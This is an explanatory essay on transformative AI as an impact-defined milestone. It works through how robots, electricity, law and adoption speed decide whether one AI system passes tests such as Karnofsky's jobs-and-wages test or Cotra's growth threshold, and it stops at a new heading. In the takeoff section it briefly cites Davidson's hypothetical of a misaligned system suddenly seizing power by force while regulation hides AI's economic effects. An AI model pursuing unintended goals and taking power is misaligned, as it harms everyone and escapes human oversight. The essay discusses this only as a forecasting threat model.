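# How robotics, energy, regulation and adoption speed decide whether an AI system counts as transformative

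## What an impact-defined milestone is and how the world enters it

An impact-defined milestone is a threshold in the development of artificial intelligence (AI) that is defined by an effect on the world, such as a certain rate of economic growth. A capability-defined milestone is instead defined by what an AI system can do under given test conditions. The best-known impact-defined milestone is transformative AI (TAI), which is roughly AI that changes human life as much as farming or industry did. Forecasters try to predict when it will arrive, and some accounts of how AI could cause a catastrophe start from it.

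Whether an AI system reaches such a milestone depends on the conditions around it as well as its abilities. An AI that could do most office work will change little where the law forbids firms to use it, or where there is only enough electricity to run a few copies. Some researchers see this dependence as a defect in the milestone. Others think it is appropriate for certain threats, because those threats cannot begin without robots, power stations or widespread use of AI.

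### Threat models and prerequisites

A threat model is a step-by-step account of how AI could cause a specified catastrophe. It need not be a prediction. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) compares threat modelling to risk work at NASA, where mission planners look for failures plausible enough to explore or prevent, without having to prove that any will happen.

*Threat Models (AI)*, a reference page on the discussion forum LessWrong, gives AI safety researcher Rohin Shah's formula for the ideal threat model, which combines a development model with a risk model. The development model explains how people come to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches humans at most cognitive tasks. The risk model explains how AGI then leads to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or some comparably permanent ruin. Milestones matter where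 the two models meet, because the development model has to end with the risk model's prerequisite, which is whatever must exist before the harm becomes possible.

Prerequisites can be very different in kind. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) considers an AI model that can advise a nonexpert on producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging chemical or biological weapon. The prerequisite here is a skill of the model, although much else has to go wrong before anyone dies, including somebody wanting the weapon and the developer leaving the model open to misuse.

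In Bales's own threat model, AI instead brings a cluster of harms, including disinformation, lower wages and wider access to dangerous weapons, which worsen one another until together they amount to a catastrophe. Bales takes certain claims about the future as given, without arguing for them, and explores what would follow. One of these claims is that AI becomes pervasive, with a central role in the economy and a growing one in military affairs and research. A system that nobody used would not meet that condition, however well it did on tests.

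### Two kinds of milestone

The Institute for Law & AI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* covers 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI. It sorts the terms into four groups, according to whether they describe a system's form, how developers might build it, its effects on society, or particular critical capabilities. This section uses a coarser distinction, between what a system can do and what happens in the world because of it.

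Karnofsky's weapons threshold is an example of a capability-defined milestone. He sketches a possible test in which the model guides an amateur from start to finish through a harmless task that is as difficult as making the weapon. He concedes that passing a controlled test never proves that the model raises the risk outside it, but evaluators could run the test before the model had any customers.

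Many people who define AGI want a definition that doesn't depend on deployment. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) sets out six principles for a good definition, one of which is to focus on potential rather than deployment. For example, if AI had to have replaced a certain share of human work to count as AGI, the definition would depend on real-world deployment and therefore on legal and social hurdles. A demonstration would be enough if AI only had to be capable of replacing that work. Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) continues in this direction with a framework built on cognitive abilities.

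One example of an impact-defined milestone is growth of 10 percent a year in world output. This is one of the economic definitions of AGI in *AGI*, a short guide from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Even with unlimited access to a model, an evaluator would need economic statistics to tell whether the world had reached this milestone.

The two kinds of milestone can also be reached many years apart. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) distinguish three stages. The first is capability, when some system first has an ability, probably inside the company that built it. The second is deployment, when people build that capability into widely used products and workflows. The third is societal transformation, when the effects on productivity, labour markets or national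 security become measurable at a significant scale. Capability-defined milestones belong to the first stage and impact-defined milestones to the third. Sarma and colleagues point out that a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right.

### Transformative AI

The term "transformative AI" became common largely because of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky (2016) used it in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* for any AI that "precipitates a transition comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or ...".

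Transformative AI is defined by its effects rather than by a list of human-like abilities partly because Open Philanthropy was using the concept to choose which causes to fund. Among its main questions about any cause were how many people it affects and how deeply, and a definition based on effects addresses both directly. This definition also let Karnofsky set aside arguments about whether machines could have consciousness or emotions, which have little bearing on the size of the change.

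A list of abilities would also have left out cases that Karnofsky cared about. An AI might read the scientific literature, form hypotheses and design experiments well enough to speed up technology as much as the industrial revolution did, and still lack many things that any adult can do. Another might transform surveillance by cutting the labour needed to interpret large amounts of data. Neither system would have to count as AGI. Karnofsky gave at least a 10 percent chance of transformative AI within 20 years partly because there seemed to be many routes to it, not all of which required copying most of what a human brain does.

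"Transformative AI" refers to a larger change than the term suggests. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, Muehlhauser complained that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it, possibly because "fourth industrial revolution" usually refers to something much smaller. To show the scale, Muehlhauser charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. They changed much more after the industrial revolution than after the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars.

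In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2022) distinguish three levels of impact. "Narrowly transformative" AI could irreversibly change one domain, as nuclear weapons changed warfare. "Transformative" AI could change most of life, as electricity did. "Radically transformative" AI could match the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky's term "transformative AI" corresponds to their "radically transformative" level, not their "transformative" one.

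### One system, two worlds

Let s stand for an AI system, meaning a trained model together with the software around it. A capability test gives s a set of tasks and returns a score, C(s). In 2025, for example, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues defined AGI as matching the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and tested models across ten cognitive domains. Sarma and colleagues report that GPT-4 scored 27 percent on these tests and GPT-5 scored 57 percent. A model may do better with more time or better tools, but the tester fixes those conditions in advance, so the same system should score about the same in Lagos as in Oslo, and next year as this year.

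An impact test needs a second ingredient: w, the state of the world in which people use the system. Write I(s, w) for the size of the effect and T for the threshold. The system passes when I(s, w) is greater than T. Nothing then prevents the following:

I(s, w₁) > T, while I(s, w₂) < T.

The s is the same in both expressions, down to the last parameter. It passes in the first world and fails in the second.

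An invented case shows how this can happen. Suppose a system can design 1,000 promising drugs a year, and the milestone is more than 200 newly tested drugs a year. In w₁ the hospitals can run trials on 400 drugs a year, and in w₂ on 50. Trials can only use drugs that exist, and a drug without a trial does not count, so the effect is whichever number is smaller:

I(s, w) = min(drugs designed, drugs the hospitals can test).

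That gives 400 in w₁, a pass, and 50 in w₂, a fail. A system ten times better would still give 50 in w₂ and miss the milestone, while a much weaker system that produces only 250 designs a year would comfortably reach it in w₁. The original system could also pass in w₂ a few years later without retraining, if somebody built more hospitals.

The invented case is artificially rigid, because in practice people find ways round a shortage. Better computer simulations might replace some of the trials. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, which is zero in the invented case. At any value below 1, the scarce input still limits output, no matter how much there is of the other.

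Whether the milestone is reached depends on the system as well as the world. A system that can design no useful drugs fails in every world. If the threshold is low enough, or the system strong enough, I(s, w) may exceed T in every world anyone considers likely. The world w makes a difference when I(s, w) exceeds T in some plausible worlds but not in others.

*AGI is not a milestone*, an essay by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan in their newsletter AI Snake Oil, makes the same point without symbols. OpenAI's 2018 definition of AGI requires highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The essay argues that this is "a property of the state of the world" and not of an AI system. In its example, whether an AI can outperform a medical researcher depends in part on whether society lets AI systems run large experiments on people. If society does not allow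 this, the AI cannot do the researcher's job, whatever its abilities.

### What the world has to supply

The hospitals in the invented case are a complementary input, something besides the model that must be in place for its work to have an effect. These inputs can be physical, like robots and power stations, or they can be permits, trained staff and reorganised firms.

Diffusion is the spread of a technology into use, and the diffusion lag is the time between a technology being able to do a task and being widely used for it. Electricity is the standard example. According to Sarma and colleagues, productivity gains across whole sectors of American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electric power. That interval ends later than the diffusion lag, since it runs until the gains appear in the statistics. AI may well spread faster because it can reach users through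 the internet almost at once. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch, though signing up for a chatbot is a much smaller step than rebuilding a factory around a new source of power.

Strictly speaking, w contains everything outside the system. Four parts of it recur whenever people argue about how fast AI will change the economy:

- Robotics: whether there are machines to carry out the physical work that a model can plan or direct.
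- Energy: whether there is enough electricity, and enough computer chips to use it, to run the model in large numbers.
- Regulation: whether the law allows anyone to use a capable system for a given job.
- Adoption speed: how quickly people and firms take up a system that they are able and allowed to use, and change how they work to suit it.

The four factors overlap and affect one another. A slow permit for a power line is both a regulatory and an energy problem, and firms may put off reorganising until they know what the law will be. But each factor can limit a system's effects even when the other three are favourable, so they are worth varying one at a time.

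Some definitions count a system as transformative only once it has actually had the effect, as with Karnofsky's word "precipitates". Others require only that the system could have the effect if people used it. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes transformative AI as algorithms that would fully automate human labour "if implemented", and Karnofsky's longer definition depends on what AI systems are "capable of". Definitions of this second kind still need assumptions about the world, because what a system could do depends on which robots, power supplies and laws we assume it has to work with.

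## Robotics: Karnofsky's jobs-and-wages test and an AI that can only work remotely

Karnofsky's 2016 essay contains a second, longer definition of transformative AI, intended to help readers judge for themselves whether it has arrived. AI is transformative under this definition if it fits at least one of three descriptions:

- AI systems that could do everything human scientists do, without human help, in developing some other technology that people eventually credit as the main driver of a change on the scale of the industrial revolution.
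- AI systems that could do the tasks behind most full-time jobs worldwide in 2016, "and/or" over 50 percent of world wages, without human help and for about what it would cost to employ people.
- AI-based technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that itself becomes the main driver of such a change.

Only the jobs-and-wages description includes numbers. Karnofsky thought that AI this broad would probably be enough to transform the economy. He also thought it would be far better than people in some fields, so it would likely fit one of the other descriptions too. He still called the whole definition "far from precise".

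The 2016 date keeps the threshold fixed. If machines took over most office work, office work might soon earn a much smaller share of wages, and a system that had passed a test based on current shares could then fail it. The "and/or" is harder to interpret because it leaves open whether a system has to pass on jobs, on wages or on both.

An AI system can pass Karnofsky's test without being deployed. But much of the world's work in 2016 consisted of lifting, driving, cooking and cleaning, and an AI can only do those things if it has suitable machinery.

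### A model that can do every remote job

Suppose a company with no robots trains a model that can perfectly do every job a person could do entirely from home, at almost no cost.

In *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?*, Dingel and Neiman (2020) estimated the size of this category to see how much of the economy could continue during the COVID-19 pandemic. They found that 37 percent of US jobs can be done entirely at home. These jobs pay more than average and account for 46 percent of US wages, assuming workers in every occupation work the same hours. Both figures are below half, so the model fails the test on both jobs and wages in the US.

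Now give the model some robots, and let r be the share of the remaining wage bill that covers work the robots can do. The model passes on wages when

46 + 54r > 50,

which means that r must be above 4/54, or about 7.4 percent. The same sum for jobs is 37 + 63q > 50, where q is the share of the remaining jobs that the robots can do, and q must be above 20.6 percent. Robots that could do a tenth of the remaining work on either measure would therefore take the model past the wage threshold but leave it well short of the jobs threshold.

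The result also depends on location. In the San Jose area of California, people could do 51 percent of jobs at home, and those jobs account for 66 percent of wages. Around Fort Myers, Florida, the figures are 28 and 34 percent. If the test applied to one city at a time, the model without robots would pass in San Jose and fail in Fort Myers.

Even if the model fails the jobs-and-wages test, it might still count as transformative under the description about scientists, because some research needs no laboratory. But that description depends on which technology people "ultimately" credit with the change, so nobody could apply it with confidence at the time.

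### How firm the 37 percent is

Dingel and Neiman used surveys of workers in almost 1,000 occupations from O*NET, a database sponsored by the US Department of Labor. They ruled out an occupation if it met any of 15 conditions, such as the typical worker using email less than once a month, spending most of the time walking, or rating handling objects as very important to the job. They counted every other occupation as work that people could do at home. They describe the result as an upper bound, because the conditions rule out jobs that are clearly impossible to do at home but leave in many that would just be difficult.

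Both authors also rated the occupations by hand, with broadly similar results, but the survey method classifies some jobs strangely, counting childcare workers and couriers as able to work from home and travel agents as unable to. It also counts 98 percent of the country's 8.8 million teachers as able to work from home, which seemed sensible in 2020, when many schools were teaching remotely. Without teachers, the share of jobs that can be done from home falls from 37 percent to about 31 percent.

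A different change reverses the wage result. A job is ruled out as remote if serving or working directly with the public is very important to it. Occupations ruled out by this condition alone account for 8.6 percent of US jobs and 6.3 percent of wages. The condition makes sense for a person working from home during a pandemic, but an AI could deal with at least some of the public through a screen. If all of these occupations counted as remote, the model would cover about 52 percent of wages and pass the wage test without robots.

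*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) draws the boundary much more widely. Its economic model divides workers into two groups, with 62.4 percent of US workers in "cognitive occupations". That group includes teachers, most of whom are already in the 37 percent, but also all sales and office staff and all health practitioners, such as nurses. Dingel and Neiman estimate that only 5 percent of health practitioners' jobs can be done at home. An AI that could do everything in the cognitive occupations would pass Karnofsky's test on US jobs, but some of that work, such as moving patients and stocking shelves, is physical.

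| What the model can do | Share of US jobs | Share of US wages | Over half? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs that people can do at home, per Dingel and Neiman | 37% | 46% | Neither |
| The same, without teachers | about 31% | below 46% | Neither |
| The same, with teachers and the jobs ruled out only by contact with the public | about 46% | about 52% | Wages |
| All "cognitive occupations", per Korinek and colleagues | 62.4% | not given | Jobs |

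All of these figures count whole jobs, whereas Karnofsky's test counts tasks. Counting tasks would credit the model with remote work inside jobs that are not remote, such as a nurse's paperwork, but it would also exclude any physical work inside jobs that are mostly remote.

The larger problem is that the test covers the whole world. Dingel and Neiman applied their classification to 85 other countries and found that people could do more than 40 percent of jobs at home in Sweden and the United Kingdom, but fewer than 25 percent in Mexico and Turkey. These figures may be too high for poorer countries, because they assume each occupation involves the same work everywhere as it does in the United States. The economist Fernando Saltiel instead used surveys from ten developing economies and found shares between 5 and 23 percent. In Ghana the share was roughly 5 percent, compared with 14 percent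 under the American classification.

The model therefore fails the jobs test by a wider margin worldwide than in the United States. The result for wages is less certain, because rich countries pay a large part of the world's wages and Dingel and Neiman give wage shares only for the United States. Their US figures imply that remote jobs pay about 45 percent more than other jobs. In a country where a quarter of jobs are remote, those jobs would have to pay three times as much as the rest to make up half of all wages. The model probably fails on world wages too, but the available figures are not enough to be sure.

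### Whether the robot is part of the AI system

So far, robots have counted as part of the world rather than part of the AI system, so a model can become transformative because an unrelated company builds a better robot. The robot could instead count as part of the system, as the software around a model does. The model alone and the model with a robot would then be different systems, and only the second would pass the test.

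The second reading seems closer to Karnofsky's wording, since a system with no arms is not capable of lifting a crate. It also makes the test easier to run, because a single laboratory prototype could show what the system can do.

But the cost clause makes the test depend on conditions outside the AI system, because the cost of a given robot depends on how many the factory makes. Elon Musk's target price for Tesla's Optimus robot is roughly $20,000, which assumes large-scale production. Morgan Stanley has estimated that the parts for one version would cost $50,000 to $60,000 at low volume. Both figures appear in *China's humanoid robots aren't smart enough to take your job*, a 2026 Reuters investigation that SigmaLive republished.

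The price of human labour varies too. If a robot costs P dollars, works H hours before it wears out and works at a fraction e of human speed, then the hardware cost of one human-hour of work is

P / (H × e).

The average price of Kuavo, a full-size robot from the Chinese company Leju, was about $46,000 in 2025. If it lasts 12,000 working hours, or three years at about twice a full-time worker's hours, the hardware would cost about $3.80 to do what a person does in an hour, assuming it works at full human speed. That rises to about $7.70 at half speed and $19 at a fifth. Electricity, repairs and supervision would be extra. For a job that pays $20 an hour, the half-speed robot is cheap and the slower one roughly breaks even, but for a job that pays $3 an hour, even the full-speed robot costs more than a person.

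Karnofsky does not say whether the cost condition applies to each task separately or to all the work together. If it applies to all the work together, expensive robots matter much less, because the model does work that accounts for 46 percentage points of US wages for almost nothing. The robots doing the last four points could then cost more than twelve times as much as the people they replace without raising the total cost above that of human labor. Robots that expensive would not meet the condition if it applies to each task separately.

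### General-purpose robots in late 2026

Most attempts at a general-purpose robot are now humanoids, which have arms, a torso and usually a head, and move on legs or wheels. Manufacturers shipped about 20,000 of them in 2025, according to BofA Global Research figures that Reuters quotes. In the first half of 2026 they shipped nearly 25,000, more than five times as many as in the first half of 2025, according to market research firm IDC's data in Gasgoo's *AgiBot Leads Global Humanoid Robot Shipments With Over 8,600 Units in H1* (2026).

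Other counts for the same six months differ widely. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists worldwide estimates of 19,100 and 22,000 from two research firms, and a Chinese industry alliance's figure of over 30,000 for Chinese companies alone. Liao Yifan (2026) reports in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* that the head of another industry body put Chinese shipments above 40,000.

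Most of these robots are not replacing workers. According to Counterpoint, the research firm behind the 22,000 figure, more than 60 percent went into entertainment, education, research and collecting training data (Yang Liang 2026, on the Chinese news site DoNews). About 19 percent went into guiding visitors and shop work, 13 percent into manufacturing and 5 percent into warehousing. Factories and warehouses therefore got roughly 4,000 robots in six months, some of them for trials.

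Governments are also buying many of the robots. Reuters reviewed nearly 1,000 Chinese public tenders and found at least $230 million of spending on humanoids and related items in the first half of 2026, up from $62 million a year earlier. Sales are therefore weaker evidence than usual of whether the robots are worth their price to an ordinary employer.

The best results come from narrow jobs. The Chinese company Galbot has robots picking medicines from pharmacy shelves in more than two dozen cities. Each robot takes about a minute to pick and prepare a product, and Galbot reports a success rate above 95 percent. Galbot has not timed the robots against people, but thinks they may get as much done as people overall because they can work continuously.

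Factory work is harder. UBTech, another large Chinese maker, said in January 2026 that its robots were about half as efficient as humans, according to The Irish Times' *Robots only half as efficient as humans, says leading Chinese producer* (2026). An analyst in the same article thought that 80 percent of human efficiency might be enough, since robots take no breaks or holidays. UBTech's Walker S2 also fails Karnofsky's requirement that the AI work unaided, because a person has to change its hands or tools between tasks, according to TechSpot's *These humanoid robots can only work half as fast as humans*. The carmaker Geely tested UBTech robots on sorting and carrying, but told Reuters that robotic arms and automated vehicles still do all the key tasks on its assembly line.

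Robots have more trouble in unfamiliar places. In September 2026 the American company Figure reported testing its robots in 30 homes that were new to them, on tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that the robots finished the whole task in 56 percent of trials. Few people would pay a cleaner who left almost half the jobs unfinished, but the rate was only 9 percent for a Figure model trained without the company's data on human behaviour.

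Production could grow quickly. Morgan Stanley raised its forecast for Chinese humanoid shipments in 2026 from 28,000 to 50,000, as Chloe Liao (2026) reports in *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026*. A Chinese industry ministry official expects the country to build more than 100,000 this year. UBTech plans to be able to make 10,000 industrial humanoids a year by 2027, according to Shenzhen Government Online. BofA forecasts worldwide shipments of 1.2 million a year by 2030, or 60 times the 2025 figure. To reach that, shipments would have to multiply by about 2.3 each year, which is much slower than the growth IDC measured in early 2026.

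Even 1.2 million robots a year is small next to the number of jobs involved. Dingel and Neiman's figures imply about 144 million US jobs in total. If robots had to do 7.4 percent of the non-remote ones, that would be between six and seven million jobs. At one robot per job, filling them would take more than five years of the whole world's output at the 2030 rate. Karnofsky's test depends only on what AI is capable of, so it might not require anyone to build all those robots. A test that required robots to be doing the work would be met years later.

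### Whether capable AI would soon solve robotics

The example of the remote-only model assumes that robotics doesn't advance as the model improves, but it might, because robotics research is partly remote work. A company with this model could assign millions of copies to designing robots and writing their software. Understanding AI's *The case for—and against—rapid AI-driven growth* sets out this argument and identifies its weakness as the assumption that progress in robotics is limited more by a lack of intelligence than by a lack of real-world experiments.

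Some recent evidence supports the assumption. Chinese companies already make excellent robot bodies, and the executives and researchers who spoke to Reuters mostly blamed the software for the robots' limitations. "The robots' IQ is too low," said Tang Wenbin, who runs a robotics company. Figure's jump from 9 to 56 percent came from better training data. Factories also seem able to expand quickly. One Chinese supplier went from planning a plant to production in four months, with help from the local government, and aims to raise the plant's capacity from 10,000 robots a year to 500,000 by 2030. China can already build far more humanoids than commercial customers want, so an AI that made them useful would not have to wait for the first factories to be built.

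There is also evidence against it. At a training centre in the Chinese city of Liuzhou, people wearing headsets control humanoid robots. This comes close to putting a human mind in a robot body, yet an experienced trainer gets one usable movement in about 50 attempts, and a novice one in 300. If the robots needed only more intelligence, these trainers should do much better. The comparison is imperfect because a headset and hand controllers give a person little sense of touch, and a movement used to train other robots may have to meet a higher standard than one that only completes the task. But the low success rates suggest that the robots' bodies, or the means of controlling them, are part of the problem. TechSpot adds that continuous factory work will require more durable joints and better power management.

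The two sides also disagree about how quickly anyone can collect enough data. Chatbots learned largely from text that already existed, while robots need recordings of physical work. The industry has roughly 500,000 hours of high-quality data and needs about 100 million, according to industry estimates that the analyst Poe Zhao cited to Reuters. Zhao thinks neither money nor more robots can close this gap quickly.

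That may be too pessimistic. If China builds 100,000 humanoids this year and each one records 1,000 good hours, or less than three hours a day over a year, the total comes to 100 million hours. But a robot that dances at promotional events records very little about factory work, and if only one attempt in 50 is usable, collecting 100 million good hours could take decades. Better AI might help by learning more from each hour or by replacing some of the recordings with simulation. Nobody yet knows how far either could go, particularly for tasks that require millimetre accuracy.

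To pass on US wages, the model would need robots to do work that accounts for only 7.4 percent of the remaining wage bill, and it could start with the easiest work, such as picking products from shelves or moving boxes around a warehouse. The robots would not have to be humanoid. The carmaker Xiaomi says it has automated 91 percent of the assembly process at its Beijing plant, where the body workshop uses over 700 industrial robots, and a very capable model might design similar machines for many other workplaces. Passing on jobs worldwide would be much harder, because robots would have to do a larger share of the work, much of it in countries where people do it for less than a robot costs.

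## Physical capital: the growth test and Davidson's takeoff model

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Karnofsky's at Open Philanthropy, added a growth rate to his comparison with the industrial revolution in a draft report on when transformative AI might arrive. Cotra defined AI as transformative if it makes gross world product (GWP), the total output of the world economy, grow by about 20 to 30 percent a year, compared with the usual rate of about 3 percent. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, quotes this definition and separately defines growth above 30 percent as "explosive".

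At 3 percent annual growth, the world economy doubles in about 23 years. At 20 percent it doubles in less than four years, and at 30 percent in just over two and a half.

Davidson wanted to know whether economics rules out explosive growth. Output per person in the richest countries has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years. In a survey about growth up to 2100, every expert thought it 90 percent likely that average growth would stay below 5 percent a year. But over a longer period, growth has sped up. It took thousands of years to rise from 0.03 to 0.3 percent a year, and then only a few hundred to reach 3 percent. Davidson concluded that explosive growth by 2100 is plausible but far from certain.

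Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, use a slightly stricter test. World output in some year must be at least 30 percent above its highest level in any earlier year, so that a rapid recovery from a war or pandemic doesn't count as explosive growth.

### What "wherever profitable" leaves in

Cotra's definition assumes that people use the software everywhere it would be profitable, so slow adoption can't make a system fail the test. If half the world's firms ignore an AI that would make them money, the test still counts them as using it.

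But whether a use is profitable depends on prices that have nothing to do with the model. A firm gains by giving a job to an AI when

value of the work > running cost + machine cost + compliance cost.

With the same AI system, a job worth $20 an hour may or may not be profitable to automate, depending on supervision rules and running costs. The half-speed robot's hardware costs about $7.70 for each hour of human work it replaces. Suppose computing, electricity and repairs add $5, and the law requires a human supervisor who earns $40 an hour. If one supervisor can oversee robots doing ten people's work, supervision adds $4, and the total of $16.70 makes the job profitable to automate. If the law requires a supervisor for every two people's work, the total is $32.70 and the job no longer counts toward the test. The job also fails the test under the looser law if computing, electricity and repairs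 cost $15 instead of $5.

Whether a use is profitable also depends on how many firms run the AI. One firm could run it at today's price for computer chips, but if every firm did so at once, the demand might push that price up until some uses stopped being profitable. Even when a use is profitable at any likely price, output can't grow until somebody builds the machines, such as robots for every farm that wants one.

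### Whether growth is the right thing to measure

The writer Magnus Vinding has two objections to the growth definition that bear on this dependence.

One difficulty with the growth test is attribution. Suppose growth rises tenfold while software's share of the economy stays roughly where it is now. The software might be only one of several things the growth required, just as the industrial revolution arguably had several necessary causes. It would then be unclear whether the software counts as transformative.

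Davidson has a partial answer in the *Takeoff speeds report* (2023), a study of how suddenly advanced AI might arrive. He expects growth to stay steady or slow down without advanced AI or one of a few other breakthroughs, such as radical biotechnology. If growth accelerated and no other cause stood out, he would give AI most of the credit. This works if AI is the only new thing, but less well if a capable model has existed for ten years and growth takes off only when cheap robots arrive, because the growth then needs both. Davidson runs into a small version of this problem. If output equals the number of human workers multiplied by the number of AIs, removing either group reduces output to zero, so there is no obvious way to divide the credit.

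Vinding's other objection is that AI could transform the world slowly. If the economy grew by only 1 percent a year for 150 years, it would end up about four and a half times as large, far below Cotra's threshold. But AI could change the values that guide society over that time and lock in the new ones, which is one of the outcomes people worry about most.

Karnofsky replied that a footnote in Cotra's report allows for AI that is transformative without producing the GDP growth described. He agreed that the concept remains vague and unsuitable for professional forecasters, but thought that most people could get a good idea of what it refers to. Vinding disagreed, and pointed out that people were nevertheless forecasting the year in which transformative AI would be developed. The footnote covers the slow case by including systems that don't meet the growth threshold, but that threshold was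 what made this definition more precise than Karnofsky's original one.

### Capability takeoff and impact takeoff

The *Takeoff speeds report* separates two things people often mean by the speed of AI progress. Capability takeoff is how quickly AI abilities improve as AI systems collectively approach and pass human intelligence. Impact takeoff is how quickly the world goes from feeling a significant effect of AI to feeling a transformative one. For economic effects, Davidson says impact takeoff starts when AI adds about $5 trillion a year to world GDP and ends when the growth rate has risen something like tenfold.

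A fast capability takeoff makes a fast impact takeoff more likely, but either can outpace the other. If regulations and safety concerns keep advanced AI out of the economy and then weaken over several decades, capabilities will rise quickly while their economic effects grow slowly. Impact will rise faster than capability if more advanced systems come into wide use more quickly than earlier ones did. In Davidson's extreme example, regulation blocks almost all of AI's economic effects until a misaligned system (one that pursues goals its developers did not intend) suddenly takes power by force. A forecaster watching only GDP would see nothing unusual before the takeover.

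Davidson thinks impact takeoff is probably more important than capability takeoff, but he trusts his forecasts of capability more. A forecast of impact needs all the assumptions of a capability forecast, plus others about equipment, regulation and the work of fitting AI into firms. Those extra assumptions may also differ between domains. For example, a shortage of physical equipment might hold back technological progress in general but still leave whoever controls the AI with a huge military advantage. However, statisticians already measure GDP, while some of Davidson's capability measures come from his own model and may not match anything measurable in the real world.

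One of these capability measures is the share of cognitive tasks that AI can "readily" perform, with each task weighted by how much people earned from doing it in 2020. AI can readily perform a task if the engineering and workflow changes needed for it to do the task in practice would be profitable, and if organisations could make those changes within a year if they treated them as a priority.

The word "readily" therefore makes a measure of capability depend partly on organisations. An insurer with well-kept digital records might be able to hand its claims work to an AI in six months, while one with paper files in forty offices might need three years. The AI can readily process claims at the first insurer but not at the second. If most insurers were like the second and then digitised their files, the share of tasks that AI could readily perform would rise without any change to the AI.

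This condition is reasonable because a system that could do a job only after years of work by the people around it is less capable, in an ordinary sense, than one that could start next week. A better model might also read the paper files itself. But the one-year limit makes the measure depend partly on the model and partly on the world around it. The measure leaves out the law and resistance from people who would lose their jobs, which Davidson treats as separate reasons a task might stay with humans. His measure of full automation adds a condition that there is enough computing power.

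### Why unlimited cognitive labour might only quadruple output

The *Takeoff speeds report* also estimates how far AI's effects could lag behind its abilities. In Davidson's model, if technology and physical capital (buildings, machines, vehicles and so on) stay fixed, increasing cognitive labour without limit raises GDP only about fourfold, because some physical inputs are essential. A builder, for example, needs bricks however good the advice he gets. Going from 100 billion human-level AIs to a trillion might therefore raise GDP by much less than a factor of two.

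This result comes from the type of equation in the model. According to the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, the core of the model is three "constant elasticity of substitution" (CES) production functions, which cover goods and services, hardware research and software research. A simple function of this type, with two inputs, is

Y = [aK^r + (1 − a)L^r]^(1/r).

Y is output, K is physical capital and L is cognitive labour from people or AI. The weight a reflects how important capital is. The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − r), so it is below 1 whenever r is negative.

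Let a = 0.5, r = −0.5 and K = 1. These values are illustrative and are not Davidson's own. The equation becomes

Y = [0.5 + 0.5/√L]^(−2).

When L = 1, output is 1. As L grows, the term 0.5/√L shrinks towards zero and the bracket approaches 0.5, so output approaches an upper limit of 0.5^(−2), which is 4. Ten times as much cognitive labour raises output to 2.3, a hundred times to 3.3, and ten thousand times to 3.9.

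For any negative r, the ceiling is K × a^(1/r). It is proportional to K, so doubling capital would raise it to 8. It is also very sensitive to r. The table keeps a at 0.5 and shows the ceiling for four values of r, along with the yearly growth if output reaches the ceiling in ten years or in five.

| r | Elasticity of substitution | Ceiling on output | Growth over ten years | Growth over five years |
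|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.33 | 1.4 times | 3.5% a year | 7% a year |
| −1 | 0.50 | 2 times | 7% a year | 15% a year |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 4 times | 15% a year | 32% a year |
| −0.25 | 0.80 | 16 times | 32% a year | 74% a year |

Erdil and Besiroglu cite a plausible range of 0.45 to 0.87 for the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour in the US economy. With a at 0.5, the ceiling could be anywhere from 1.8 to about 100 times current output, so the fourfold figure is only one possibility. The elasticity estimates also come from an economy in which capital and labour changed by ordinary amounts, and nobody knows whether they would hold if cognitive labour grew a millionfold.

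The ceiling also assumes that capital stays in its existing uses. In a different calculation, Erdil and Besiroglu let the economy move all its remaining inputs to the tasks that AI cannot do. If those make up half of all tasks and r is again −0.5, output rises eightfold instead of fourfold, because the remaining tasks get twice the inputs. Some capital can move this way, such as an empty office that becomes a clinic, but an oil refinery can't become a hospital.

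### The same fourfold rise can pass or fail

If the ceiling is fourfold and the economy reaches it in ten years, growth averages about 15 percent a year, which fails both Cotra's test and Davidson's. If it takes five years, growth averages about 32 percent and passes both. To average 20 percent growth, the economy would have to reach the ceiling in about seven and a half years, and to average 30 percent, in a little over five. Adding the ordinary 3 percent growth that might have happened anyway raises the ten-year figure to 18 percent, which still fails.

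The faster economy passes the growth test only for those five years. After that, growth falls back to the rate that capital and technology can sustain. Economists call a one-time rise in output like this a level effect, as opposed to a growth effect, which is a lasting rise in the growth rate. Cotra's definition, as Davidson quotes it, gives no minimum duration, so a level effect can pass if it happens quickly enough. The same AI, with the same fourfold gain, therefore counts as transformative in the faster economy but not in the slower one.

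A much larger change can also fail the growth test. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that a 10,000-fold increase in world output spread evenly over 80 years would not be explosive growth, because it works out at about 12 percent a year. Counting the quick fourfold rise but not the slow 10,000-fold one may be right for a threat model in which governments and firms cannot react in time, but it would be strange for one in which AI systems end up running an enormous industrial base.

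### Whether capital can grow fast enough

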